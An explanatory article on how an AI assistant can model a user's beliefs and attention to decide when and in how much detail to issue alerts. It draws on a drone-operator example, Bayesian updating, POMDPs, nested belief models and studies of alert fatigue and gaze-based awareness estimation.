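# Deciding When an AI Assistant Should Speak by Modelling What Its User Knows and Notices

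## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI assistant that watches a changing situation alongside a person has to keep deciding whether to speak, what to mention and how much detail to give. Most alerting systems follow a fixed rule and announce every problem in full as soon as it occurs, regardless of who is listening. Another family of methods draws on linguistics, cognitive science and AI planning to give the assistant a *user model*, which is a probabilistic description of one user's beliefs, attention and likely responses. The assistant updates this model as evidence comes in and chooses messages by predicting how each one would change the user's beliefs and attention.

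### Two drones in trouble

In an example adapted from *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2025), an operator oversees several firefighting drones. Drone 2 flies into dangerously strong wind, and one time step later drone 3's battery starts to fail. The wind speed at drone 2 and the battery charge of drone 3 are now *critical properties*, meaning monitored quantities whose values have entered a range where the user needs to act, such as a battery charge of 15% or less.

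The assistant has accurate readings for every drone but only one voice channel. A full message such as "Drone 2 wind speed is high" occupies that channel for three time steps. "Wind speed" takes two steps but doesn't identify the drone. A beep takes one step and signals only that something needs attention. The two shorter messages are *underspecified*, meaning that they could refer to several things and the user must work out which from what they already know.

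One operator, Ruth, has been expecting drone 2 to run into wind. Another, Karl, expects neither problem. Karl needs both messages in full, so the wind message fills steps 1 to 3 and the battery message cannot start until step 4, two steps after the battery became critical. For Ruth, "Wind speed" is probably enough, and the battery message can start at step 3. If she is very sure about the wind, a beep might do, and the battery message can start at step 2, when the battery becomes critical. The same beep would leave Karl searching the whole display. The right message therefore depends on what the operator already has in mind, which the assistant cannot read off any instrument.

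### Why saying everything fails

Part of the problem is that an assistant may not have time to describe everything in full. The simulated scenes that Das and colleagues built last seven time steps and contain two to four critical properties, but three full messages need nine steps. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) report that, for human listeners, an underspecified alert takes a third to two thirds of the speaking time of a full one. In the illustration that opens their study with human operators, a system that names every problem in full runs out of time one word into its second alert.

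A faster channel, such as a screen that lists every warning at once, would ease the timing problem but would not increase how much a person can process. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identified attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can take in and interpret. An operator who attends to one message has less attention for everything else.

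Walker and Rambow (1994), in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, showed the effect in a simulation. Two artificial agents, each with 12 pieces of furniture worth between 10 and 56 points, negotiated how to furnish a two-room house. Under one strategy, the agents stated the value of each piece they proposed, although both knew all the values from the start. When memory was small and looking something up in it carried no penalty, these reminders made the outcome worse because they pushed information about other furniture out of working memory. When looking things up carried a penalty, the reminders generally helped.

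A redundant message can do harm, but it can also be worth sending. Walker and Rambow explained this by distinguishing what a hearer knows from what is *salient*, meaning available in working memory at that moment. In their example, someone discussing where to eat Indian food says, "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian." Everyone present already knows this, but the speaker mentions it to bring it to mind. Similarly, Ruth may know about the wind around drone 2 but not be thinking about it while she deals with drone 4.

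Over longer periods, people can develop *alert fatigue*, the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians who received about 1.27 million clinical reminders over three and a half years. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit. It fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians accepted warnings about drug interactions and allergies even less often, less than 1% of the time overall.

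The results in Ancker and colleagues' study suggest that clinicians stop responding to alerts because of overload and uninformative repetition, rather than because the alerts become familiar. If familiarity were the cause, changing an alert's sound or appearance might be enough. The researchers did not find that responses to six newly introduced reminders fell with familiarity, although an earlier study they cite saw responses to one kind of alert fall from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their findings are associations in observational data, and clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways. Still, the findings suggest that telling people what they already know makes them less likely to respond to an assistant's later messages.

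The wider hospital literature mostly supports this. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. But in the interviews behind *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians complained about missing alerts as well as badly timed ones, because they then had to hunt for information by hand. Cutting the number of alerts is therefore a poor goal by itself, since the effect depends on which ones remain. In a robot-supervision experiment, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a learned alert policy sent fewer alerts than a fixed threshold and improved performance.

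### Situation awareness

The assistant should protect the user's *situation awareness*, the usual term for how well a person perceives, understands and anticipates what is happening in the task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In the drone example, Karl reaches the first level, perception, when he notices that drone 3's battery reads 12%. He reaches the second, comprehension, when he realises that 12% is too low for its current flight, and the third, projection, when he foresees that the drone will come down before it gets home.

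The 2022 National Academies report cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Whether an assistant does better by tracking the operator's awareness is a separate question, which the report listed as a topic for research.

Computational methods usually measure something narrower than full situation awareness. Das and colleagues (2025) score a message by the probability that the user would assign to the true values of the critical properties after receiving it. This score is close to a measure of perception. It doesn't directly measure whether the user has worked out what a low battery implies for the next five minutes.

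### Bayes' rule

The assistant can't observe a user's beliefs directly, so it has to estimate them from clues. *Bayes' rule* specifies how much a clue should change the estimate. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the clue is seen, and the *likelihood* is the probability of seeing that clue if the hypothesis is true. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the results add up to one. The result for each hypothesis is its *posterior*, the probability after the clue is taken into account.

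Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that the operator knows about the wind at drone 2. The operator then opens drone 2's flight controls. Say that an operator who knows about the wind would do this with probability 0.8, and one who does not know would do it with probability 0.2, perhaps during a routine check. (All these numbers are invented.)

- Knows, and opens the controls: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
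- Does not know, and opens the controls: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- Posterior that the operator knows: 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

One action has moved the estimate from 0.4 to 0.73. That makes a short message more attractive, but it is hardly certain enough to justify risking a drone. The estimate also depends on accurate likelihoods. If operators open those controls all the time out of habit, both likelihoods are about equal and the action barely changes the estimate.

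### Two meanings of "recursive"

Descriptions of these methods often call them recursive, and the word covers two separate ideas.

A method is *recursive over time* when the posterior from one step serves as the prior for the next. Das and colleagues (2025) quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's slogan for this, "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior". In the example, the operator opens the controls but then leaves drone 2 on its course for a whole step. Suppose this has probability 0.3 if the operator knows about the wind and 0.9 if not. Bayes' rule then lowers the estimate from 0.73 to about 0.47. The assistant does not need to store the history, because the current estimate already summarizes it. In a changing world, the assistant also adjusts the estimate between steps for what may have changed, such as the operator becoming distracted or the wind dropping.

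A method is *recursive over minds* when one agent's model contains a model of another agent, which may contain a further model. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe two robots that gather information. The first robot sees two observation points, but trees stand between the second robot and the better point. The first robot therefore keeps two models of its partner, one in which the partner can see that point (probability 0.1) and one in which it cannot (0.9). Each contains a model of what the partner expects the first robot to do. In this example, the partner has no information about what the first robot will do, so the innermost model assigns equal probability to each possibility and the nesting stops.

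Nesting could go on forever (what she thinks that I think that she thinks), but Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that it ends in practice because any agent's information about others is finite. The drone assistant can do a lot with only a few levels. Its model of Ruth includes her assumption that it speaks for a reason. That assumption lets her conclude, when she hears "Wind speed", that the assistant means the drone she was worried about.

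Either kind of recursion can occur without the other. A program that updates its estimate of a user's workload every few seconds is recursive over time, even if it never represents what the user thinks of the program. A model of how a listener interprets a single remark may be recursive over minds without involving the passage of time.

### Acting when part of the state is hidden

After estimating Ruth's beliefs, the assistant still has to decide what to say to her. The standard framework for this decision is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and a standard reference is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). "Decision process" means that an agent makes a series of choices, each of which can affect what happens next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,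 so the description of the state has to include everything relevant. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only clues to part of that state.

For the drone assistant, the state includes the condition of the drones, which it can see, and the operator's hidden beliefs and attention. Its actions are to send the full message, send the short one, beep or stay silent. Its observations include the operator's glances, clicks and spoken replies. One set of probabilities describes how each action tends to change the state, and another describes which observations each state tends to produce. A reward measures how good each outcome is, for example by how accurately the operator understands the critical properties. The POMDP literature calls the agent's probabilities over hidden states its "belief", which can be confusing here because the hidden state consists largely of the operator's beliefs.

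*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to describe assistants that can stay silent, ask, assist or act. It treats silence as an action with its own value, because it lets the assistant keep observing. If the assistant stays silent for one step, it might see that Ruth has already turned to drone 2. Asking her might reveal this more reliably, but would take up her time.

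Other papers define the hidden part differently. In *When not to help* (2025), the hidden part is the person's engagement and willingness to follow advice. The AI sees only the task and whether each human decision was correct. *MindZero* (2026) trains a small multimodal language model to keep several hypotheses about a user's mental state, each with a probability, and to update them at every step.

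Tang and colleagues note that a system described as a POMDP does not necessarily solve one. The 2025 drone planner simplifies its task by assuming it knows what the user is initially aware of and what will happen.

### Where the method comes from

The first idea came from research on text planners, programs that decide what information to put into a message. Researchers commonly assumed that a planner should include optional information unless the hearer already knew it. In 1994 Walker and Rambow modelled the hearer's attention as well as the hearer's knowledge.

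Microsoft Research began studying users' attention in the late 1990s. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that estimated a user's attention from calendars, room sound, head position and computer activity, then weighed the value of each alert against the disruption it would cause. This added live evidence about the user and an explicit measure of the harm of interrupting.

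Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee added nested models of other agents and valued a message by how much it improved the speaker's prospects. By this measure, a true remark about the temperature of a distant star has no value when two agents are assembling a bicycle. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee called their analysis "myopic" because it counted only immediate effects.

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) then explained how a vague message can succeed. It introduced the model now known as Rational Speech Acts (RSA), in which speakers choose words by simulating how a listener will interpret them, and listeners reason about speakers in turn. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99) with people's bets on which object a word referred to, but the experiments covered only single words about objects that did not move.

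Das and colleagues (2025) introduced dynamic RSA (d-RSA), which tracks the listener's beliefs as the world changes. Its full version adds user-specific priors and plans several messages ahead. In 800 simulated drone scenes, it outperformed versions that lacked either addition.

### From a model to a message

Put together, these ideas give a designer seven jobs, and the drone example needs all of them:

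1. **Represent:** decide which of the operator's beliefs, and which aspects of attention, the user model will contain.
2. **Observe:** collect clues to what the operator is looking at, listening to or busy with.
3. **Infer:** use actions and replies to estimate what the operator knows about drones 2 and 3.
4. **Predict:** work out how a full message, a short one or a beep would change the operator's attention and beliefs.
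5. **Decide:** compare the benefit of one message with the cost of interrupting.
6. **Plan:** choose an order and a level of detail for several messages, given that each one delays the next.
7. **Test:** find out whether real operators understand the messages and catch more problems.

The middle five form a loop. After each message the assistant observes the operator again, and what it sees may change what it should say next.

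## Choosing what the user model represents

A user model can hold anywhere from one number about an operator to thousands. More detail lets the assistant fit its messages more closely to Ruth or Karl, but it has to estimate everything it tracks from limited evidence and keep those estimates current while the drones fly. A sensible test for including a detail is whether a difference in it would ever change the message.

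### Four ways to describe an operator

The most direct option is to keep a separate probability distribution for every monitored fact. In Das and colleagues' planner, four drones have six properties each, 24 in total. For each property, the user model stores the probability the user assigns to each possible value. If each property had 10 possible values, the model would need 24 × 10 = 240 numbers. This representation is *factored*, meaning it splits one large description into pieces and treats them as independent.

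Without that assumption, the model would need a probability for every combination of values, and 24 properties with 10 values each have 10²⁴ combinations. No computer can store that many numbers, let alone update them every few seconds.

A factored model treats a person's beliefs about different facts as independent, but they are often correlated. Suppose Ruth thinks that a storm has reached either both drones 2 and 3 or neither, with equal probability. A factored model records a probability of 0.5 for strong wind at each drone, but not the link between them. When the assistant tells her that drone 2 is in strong wind, she infers that drone 3 is too. The model still records 0.5 for drone 3, so the assistant may use three more time steps to tell her something she has already inferred.

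Short messages can also link the user's beliefs about different properties. After hearing "Wind speed", Karl might conclude that exactly one of drones 2 and 3 is in strong wind. If he then finds calm air at drone 2, he knows that drone 3 is in strong wind. A factored model can't represent this inference because it stores his beliefs about each property separately. A designer can restore the most important links by grouping properties. Treating the four wind readings as one block takes 10⁴ = 10,000 numbers, plus 200 for the other 20 properties.

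Another way to keep the links is to store a sample of complete possible minds, called *particles*. In one particle, Ruth might expect wind at both drones and think every battery is fine. Each particle has a weight, and new evidence raises the weights of the particles that predicted it. GOMA, an assistant for household tasks, tracks its partner this way. If each particle lists one value per property, 500 particles require 12,000 entries and 500 weights.

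Particles also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single table of 240 numbers can't distinguish. A 0.5 in the table could mean that Ruth is unsure about the wind. It could also mean that the assistant can't tell whether she is sure of it or has no idea. In the first case a short reminder may settle the matter for her, while in the second it might be better to watch her a moment longer. However, a small sample of particles can miss unusual minds. If one operator in a thousand holds some odd belief, a random sample of 500 particles has about a 61% chance of missing it, and reweighting can't add it later.

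A much smaller model could leave out the user's beliefs and track a handful of attention categories, such as "looking at drone 2", "looking at another drone", "talking on the radio" and "away from the console". These categories help the assistant judge when the user will notice a message. They don't help much with wording, because the model represents Ruth and Karl identically whenever both are watching drone 4.

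An even smaller user model is a single score for engagement. The engagement model in *When not to help* is close to this. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) describes a similar approach in robotics, where the robot learns from human annotations to predict a label for whether the user currently understands it. The robot can use this label to detect that the user is confused, but not why.

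| Representation | Size in the drone example | What it helps the assistant decide |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution per property | 240 numbers | Which problem to mention, and in how much detail |
| 500 particles | 12,000 values and 500 weights | The same, allowing for links between beliefs |
| Attention categories | 4 numbers | When a message will get through |
| Engagement score | 1 number | Whether to speak at all |

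For the drone task, a factored model with a few attention categories looks like the best starting point, because most alerts concern only one property. Particles become worth the extra computation when the evidence depends on several beliefs at once, as when Ruth reroutes two drones together.

### The user as environment or as agent

All of these representations describe the operator at one moment. To predict what she will do next, the assistant also needs rules for how she changes. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) divides these rules into what she observes, how an observation changes her internal state, and how she then chooses an action.

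The designer can treat Ruth's reactions as part of how the environment responds to an alert. The result is an ordinary POMDP, for which good software exists, but that software usually assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed. Ruth's reactions may change. For example, she might learn that a beep usually means wind and start scanning the display differently. Gori and colleagues also point out that such an assistant can misjudge its own usefulness, because its poor choices may appear to succeed when the user is doing most of the task.

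The alternative is to treat the user as a second agent with her own observations, beliefs and goals. This model can represent a user who adapts to the assistant, or who does something only to teach it. The general problem is computationally intractable, so designers simplify it. If they fix the user's decision rule in advance, the problem reduces to a POMDP for the assistant alone. The drone planner does roughly this, since its simulated listener follows fixed rules for interpreting alerts and updating beliefs.

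### Beliefs about beliefs

Once the model treats Ruth as an agent, it can include her view of the assistant. The *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, represents this precisely. The agent is uncertain about both the state of the world and a model of the other agent. That model covers the other agent's beliefs, goals, possible actions and ability to observe.

Because the other agent's beliefs may concern the first agent, the models nest, and the framework counts the levels. Here is one belief about drone 3's battery at the first three levels, with invented numbers:

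- **Level 0, a belief about the world:** the assistant gives probability 0.99 to the battery being critical.
- **Level 1, which adds a belief about Ruth's belief:** the assistant gives 0.8 to Ruth thinking that the battery is probably fine, and 0.2 to her having noticed the problem.
- **Level 2, which adds a belief about Ruth's belief about the assistant's belief:** the assistant gives 0.7 to Ruth thinking that the assistant considers the battery fine, and 0.3 to her thinking that it has lost contact with drone 3 and has no idea.

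The level 1 belief gives the assistant a reason to mention the battery. The level 2 belief makes this more urgent, because Ruth has probably taken the assistant's silence as reassurance and is unlikely to check for herself.

An agent at a given level can model others only at lower levels. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) notes that no agent can therefore model another as more sophisticated than itself. The restriction also guarantees that the nesting ends, at an agent that models nobody. Such an agent can't reason about why someone sent a message, so it takes messages literally. In Gmytrasiewicz's proposal, it averages a message with its existing beliefs, using a weight that depends on how well trusting messages has worked before. This averaging doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and the paper leaves the details of setting the weight to later work.

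### Messages as part of the belief update

*Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, 2019) adds explicit messages to the interactive POMDP, which originally had none, to create the *communicative interactive POMDP*. At each step, an agent can send a message along with its physical action and receive one along with its observation. Sending a message is an action that changes the other agent's beliefs but not the physical world, and it may reduce the sender's reward. A received message is an extra observation. Messages can also be empty, which lets agents draw conclusions from silence.

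To interpret a message, the listener needs a model of the speaker. Write *s* for the state of the world, *θ* for the speaker's model before making an observation *o*, *θ′* for the speaker's model afterwards, and *m* for the message. In simplified form, the update is:

p(s, θ′ | m) ∝ p(m | θ′) × p(θ′ | o, θ) × p(o | s, θ) × p(s, θ)

From right to left, the terms are the listener's prior, how accurately the speaker can observe the world, how the observation changes the speaker's beliefs, and how likely a speaker with those beliefs is to send this message. The last of these measures sincerity.

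Gmytrasiewicz derives a speaker's sincerity from the speaker's interests, whereas many theories of conversation assume it. The speaker tends to choose the message and action that best serve those interests, so an honest message is likely when it benefits the speaker and less likely otherwise, and cooperation is one possible case.

Even an assistant that never lies has to allow for insincere messages, because operators may send them. Suppose Ruth says "Got it" after an alert. She would say this with probability 0.9 if she had understood the alert, but she might also say it with probability 0.4 if she hadn't, just to stop the voice. If the assistant starts from even odds, her reply raises its estimate of the probability that she understood to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) ≈ 0.69. An assistant that assumed she was sincere would be almost certain that she had understood.

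The full update also tracks where information came from. Gmytrasiewicz illustrates this with two agents who listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Each growl indicates the correct door 60% of the time. An agent working alone that hears two growls from the left gives probability 0.69 to the tiger being there. If a sincere partner also reports an estimate of 0.6, the probability rises to 0.77, as it would after a third growl from the left. In one sequence where every growl comes from the left, agents who exchange beliefs reach 0.94 at step 5 instead of step 8. They do not count a growl again when it is reflected in the partner's next message, because each agent's model of the partner includes what the partner has already heard. Similarly, if the drone assistant tells Karl about the wind and he repeats this a moment later, it should treat his remark as evidence that he heard the alert,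 not as new evidence about the wind.

### Why designs usually stop at about two levels

Each extra level multiplies the work. According to Gmytrasiewicz, an agent that considers up to *M* models of the other agent at each of *l* levels may have to solve *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs, each of which is hard to solve exactly. With 10 models, that means 100 problems at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4.

The planner built by Das and colleagues chooses a message by simulating a listener, who in turn imagines a literal speaker that picks at random among the messages that fit. They cite earlier work suggesting that reasoning beyond these two levels adds little in most settings.

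Deeper models may also fit people less well. *Not as rational as RSA predicts* (Mayn, Duff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 study by Franke and Degen that compared two models of how people interpret messages. The model of a listener who reasons about a literal speaker fitted most participants better than the model of a listener who reasons about a more strategic speaker. If Ruth interprets alerts in the simpler way, an assistant that assumes she reasons more elaborately will wrongly predict how she interprets them.

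Some problems need more depth. In the "Cheryl's Birthday" puzzle, Albert knows only the month of Cheryl's birthday and Bernard only the day. They work out the date by announcing in turn what they do and don't know, and a reader has to model their models of each other to follow the reasoning. Gmytrasiewicz sets no fixed limit on depth, and suggests that out-thinking a dishonest partner can protect an agent from exploitation. But there is a good case for stopping at two levels when an assistant is giving a short alert to a cooperative operator under time pressure.

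### When second-order beliefs change the message

The drone planner has two levels of nesting, but its inner level is a fixed assumption, so it never estimates what a particular operator thinks the assistant knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tests whether estimating this helps. The paper calls this ability *second-order theory of mind*, which corresponds to level 2.

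In their experiment, people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards varied in colour, fill, number and shape. A rule might put red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other, while green cards could go in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the learner responded by stating what it believed. A session ended once the teacher correctly declared that the learner knew the rule.

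Teachers can easily misjudge what a learner has understood. Someone teaching the red and blue rule may keep showing red and blue cards without ruling out shape. The second-order learner kept several models of the teacher, with different degrees of bias, and gave more weight to those that predicted the teacher's choices. When it detected that its beliefs differed from what the teacher probably thought it believed, it added a second statement to its usual one. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to be teaching shape but that fill was still possible.

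Each participant also taught two learners that had no model of the teacher. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let these learners make two ordinary statements on some turns. One did so whenever the second-order model would have added its extra statement, and the other did so at random.

The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30. They scored each card by how much information it gave the learner, relative to the best card available. After two-statement turns, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the other two, so the content of its extra statement seems to have helped. Timing also mattered. After one-statement turns, when all three learners used the same kind of sentence, people chose more informative cards for the two learners that followed the second-order model's timing than for the random one.

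The practical gains were small. People used fewer cards to finish teaching the second-order learner than the learner that shared its timing, but the overall difference among the three learners was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in total teaching time. Participants rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful (3.62 on average, against 3.14 for each of the others), though many said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

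The experiment had no first-order learner. The teacher always knew the rule, so modelling the teacher's beliefs about it would have added nothing. For drone alerts, by contrast, the assistant mainly needs to know what Ruth believes about the drones. The results therefore can't show how much a second-order model would add there.

The extra level should matter most when the user is wrong about the assistant. Suppose the assistant loses the battery signal from drone 3 while Karl assumes that it is still monitoring the battery. At level 0 it has no battery problem to report, and at level 1 it can see only that Karl is relaxed about the battery. At level 2 it can see that he is relying on a check that has stopped, and it should tell him so. If Karl already knows what the assistant can and can't see, the extra level changes nothing.

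Explaining a plan is another such case. Persiani and Hellström had a robot choose which of its planned actions to mention by estimating how much each would improve the user's picture of its plan and goal. In computer tests on six standard planning problems, the robot tended to begin with the actions that directly achieved its goal, which conveyed more information earlier than reciting the plan from the start. The method assumes that the user reasons about plans with the same kind of model as the robot. That is a strong assumption when the user has just met the robot.

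### Where the starting model comes from

Whatever the model represents, it needs initial values. The simplest choice is a uniform guess, which treats every possibility as equally likely. "Wind speed" could then equally mean any of the four drones, so the assistant estimates that the operator has only a 25% chance of picking the right one. If it knows that Ruth considers wind trouble at drone 2 twelve times as likely as at any other drone, its estimate rises to 12 / (12 + 3) = 80%.

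A briefing is the best source when there is one. Das and colleagues briefed human operators before each scene on either 75% or 30% of the problems to come, and the planner used this as its starting model. The operators then marked whether they expected each of the 24 readings to become critical, so the researchers could check that the briefing had worked. They acknowledge that this setup made the planner's estimate accurate by construction. Outside the laboratory, the assistant can learn what Ruth heard from a record of the briefing, but it still has to guess how much she remembers.

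Past sessions can reveal an operator's lasting habits, such as always expecting battery trouble. For a new operator, the assistant can start from a group average or, as Gori and colleagues describe, keep separate models for experts and novices and work out which group the operator belongs to.

Group and personal data are also easy to combine. Suppose 40% of operators remember wind warnings from a briefing, and Ruth has remembered them in nine of her last ten sessions. If the designer gives the group figure the weight of five sessions, the starting estimate of the probability that Ruth remembers a warning is (0.4 × 5 + 9) / (5 + 10) ≈ 0.73. A newcomer starts at 0.4, and their own record counts for more with each session.

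Good starting beliefs about the user are worth some effort. In the simulated drone scenes of Das and colleagues, user-specific priors alone did more than planning alone to shorten the wait before a useful alert about an unexpected problem. A real system would probably gain less because it has to estimate those priors. When the system knows little about the operator, a nearly uniform prior is safer. It makes the system waste time on full messages, but a confident but wrong prior can lead it to send a short message that the operator misreads.

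## Estimating what the user is attending to

Ruth's attention shifts within seconds, so part of any starting model the assistant has of her goes out of date as soon as she turns her head. The assistant has to estimate what she is attending to from signs such as where her eyes point, whether she is speaking and which window she has open.

### Combining clues in an office

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel used a *Bayesian network* to estimate what office workers were attending to. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, with probabilities attached. The central variable in theirs is the user's focus of attention, which can take about a dozen values, including focused writing or reviewing, browsing documents, a meeting in the office, listening to a presentation, casual conversation and travel.

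The network uses much the same evidence as the Microsoft system described earlier: calendars, room sound and computer activity, including which program is in front and mouse and keyboard use. It also takes into account the time of day and approaching deadlines. These clues are most useful in combination. An idle keyboard could mean that the user is reading or has left, but if there are also voices in the room and a calendar entry for that hour, the user is probably in a meeting.

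A fuller version, called a *dynamic* Bayesian network, adds links from each moment to the next. Suppose the drone assistant gives probability 0.7 to Ruth being on a radio call. A call continues into the next step with probability 0.8, and if she is not on a call, one starts with probability 0.1. Before any new evidence, the probability that she is on a call at the next step is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The microphone then picks up no speech from her. Silence has probability 0.3 during a call, since she may be listening, and 0.9 otherwise, so Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 0.32.

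Without the link across time, the assistant would start each step from how often Ruth is usually on the radio. If that is 20% of the time, the same moment of silence would lead it to estimate only a 0.08 probability that she is on a call, and it might talk over the person she is listening to.

The Microsoft researchers built their early networks by hand. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible learned the networks from recordings. They dropped the named activities and predicted directly whether an interruption would have a low, medium or high cost. Participants worked in their offices for five one-hour sessions while software logged events and a camera filmed over their shoulders. Afterwards, the participants watched the video and marked when the cost of interrupting them had changed. The researchers built a network for each person from 85% of the two-second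 slices of that person's recordings and tested it on the rest.

| Evidence used | Correct, participant 1 | Correct, participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common level) | 53% | 37% |
| Everything | 73% | 64% |
| Software activity, sound and camera | 69% | 63% |
| Software activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| Software activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Sound, camera and calendar only | 57% | 58% |

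Software activity contributed most to the accuracy of the estimates. Adding either calendar data or both sound and camera data raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. For the first participant, estimates from the camera alone were no better than guessing.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers drew the test slices at random from the same recordings as the training data, and the first participant's cost level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, or about once every 93 seconds. Most test slices were therefore nearly identical to slices in the training data, which would not be true of slices from a new day.

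The networks also transferred badly between people. The first participant's network was right 28% of the time for the second participant, and the second's was right 32% of the time for the first, both worse than always guessing the most common level. A network trained on data from three people, including these two, reached 55% and 66%. An estimator tuned to Ruth's habits could therefore be misleading about Karl.

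### From a gaze direction to a list of unnoticed things

For someone watching a display, gaze is a more direct clue than software activity. Much of the relevant research comes from driving. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, reviewed systems that estimate what a driver is aware of. Put together, the techniques they describe give a procedure that also suits a drone console:

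1. Find the gaze direction. A camera facing the user tracks the head and eyes, and software converts the direction into the coordinates of the car or console.
2. Widen the direction into a cone to allow for error. If the estimate can be off by 2° either way, the cone covers a circle about 4 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away, which could hold several icons. On a road 50 metres ahead, the circle is about 3.5 metres wide.
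3. Match the cone to objects. Anything inside it counts as seen.
4. Let remembered objects fade. A driver who saw a cyclist two seconds ago probably still knows about the cyclist, but that won't last indefinitely.
5. List the relevant objects that the user has never looked at or has probably forgotten.

The third step is easier on a console than on a road, because the software stores the position of every icon it draws. In a car, a program has to recognise the objects first. Deng, Yang and Bian (2026), in *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles*, placed 1,355 points by hand on objects in 400 street images and tested how well different programs named the object at each point. A fast object detector got 80.8% right at 36 images per second. A large vision-language model got 81.5% right and did much better on traffic lights (82% against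 57%), but it took about 14 seconds per image, far too long for a warning.

Programs that first cut out the shape at the gaze point got about 20% right or less. They often isolated a part, such as a taillight, which the next program could not recognise as a car. Deng and colleagues placed the gaze points themselves, so their results don't include the error of a real eye tracker. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) proposes a model that doesn't calculate a gaze point. It takes an image of the driver's face and the objects in the scene, and predicts which object, if any, the driver is looking at.

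For the fourth step, *MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to turn a driving video and a noisy gaze signal into a map of what the viewer is probably still aware of. Training pushes the map towards 1 wherever the viewer is looking and makes estimated awareness decline by a small fraction from frame to frame. It penalises sudden forgetting more than sudden noticing. It also keeps total awareness roughly constant, so attending to a new object lowers estimated awareness of others.

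A drone assistant could apply a simpler version to each reading. If Ruth's awareness of a reading starts at 1 when she looks at it and falls by 10% per step, her awareness drops below 0.5 after seven steps, and the assistant puts the reading back on the unnoticed list.

Users can forget a reading, and the reading can also change after they see it. If Ruth saw drone 3's battery at 40%, she may remember that and still be wrong about the charge once it has fallen to 12%. The assistant should therefore store the value she saw as well as the time she saw it.

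### How accurate the estimates are

To check an estimate of awareness, researchers need a separate measure of what the person knows. In *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (Zhu, Misu and colleagues, 2021), 44 participants steered along with a driving video that paused at eight intersections. At each pause the vehicles and pedestrians disappeared, and participants had to identify where these had been. This gave 1,232 answers about 28 objects.

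The simplest predictor classed a person as aware of an object if their gaze had stayed within 2.5° of it for more than 120 milliseconds. It was right 54.9% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "not aware" (55.8%). Gaze still carried some information. When the researchers varied the 2.5° limit, the rule ranked an object that people had noticed above one they had missed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

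A learned predictor that used gaze and the objects' positions reached 62.0%. Adding properties of the objects, such as movement and contrast with the background, raised this to 69.9%. Adding measures of peripheral vision raised it to 71.5%, and adding a memory limit of about seven objects raised it to 72.4%. The memory limit may not be a real improvement, because the predictor's ability to rank objects fell slightly when the researchers added it. The system is also not ready to run live, since people had to label several of the object properties by hand.

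In *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021) tested people's awareness of surrounding traffic. More than 30 participants each watched more than 30 short videos from the driver's seat of an automated car, then placed the surrounding vehicles from memory. Their errors in the number of vehicles, their positions and their relative speeds were combined into a score from 0 to 1. A model using only eye-tracking data predicted this score with a correlation of 0.719 and a root-mean-square error of 0.121.

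Some of that accuracy may reflect viewing time, because the videos lasted from 1 to 20 seconds and the model's inputs included the number of times the eyes came to rest. The score also applies to the scene as a whole, so the assistant could use a prediction like this to learn that Karl has a poor picture of the situation, but not to identify which drone to mention.

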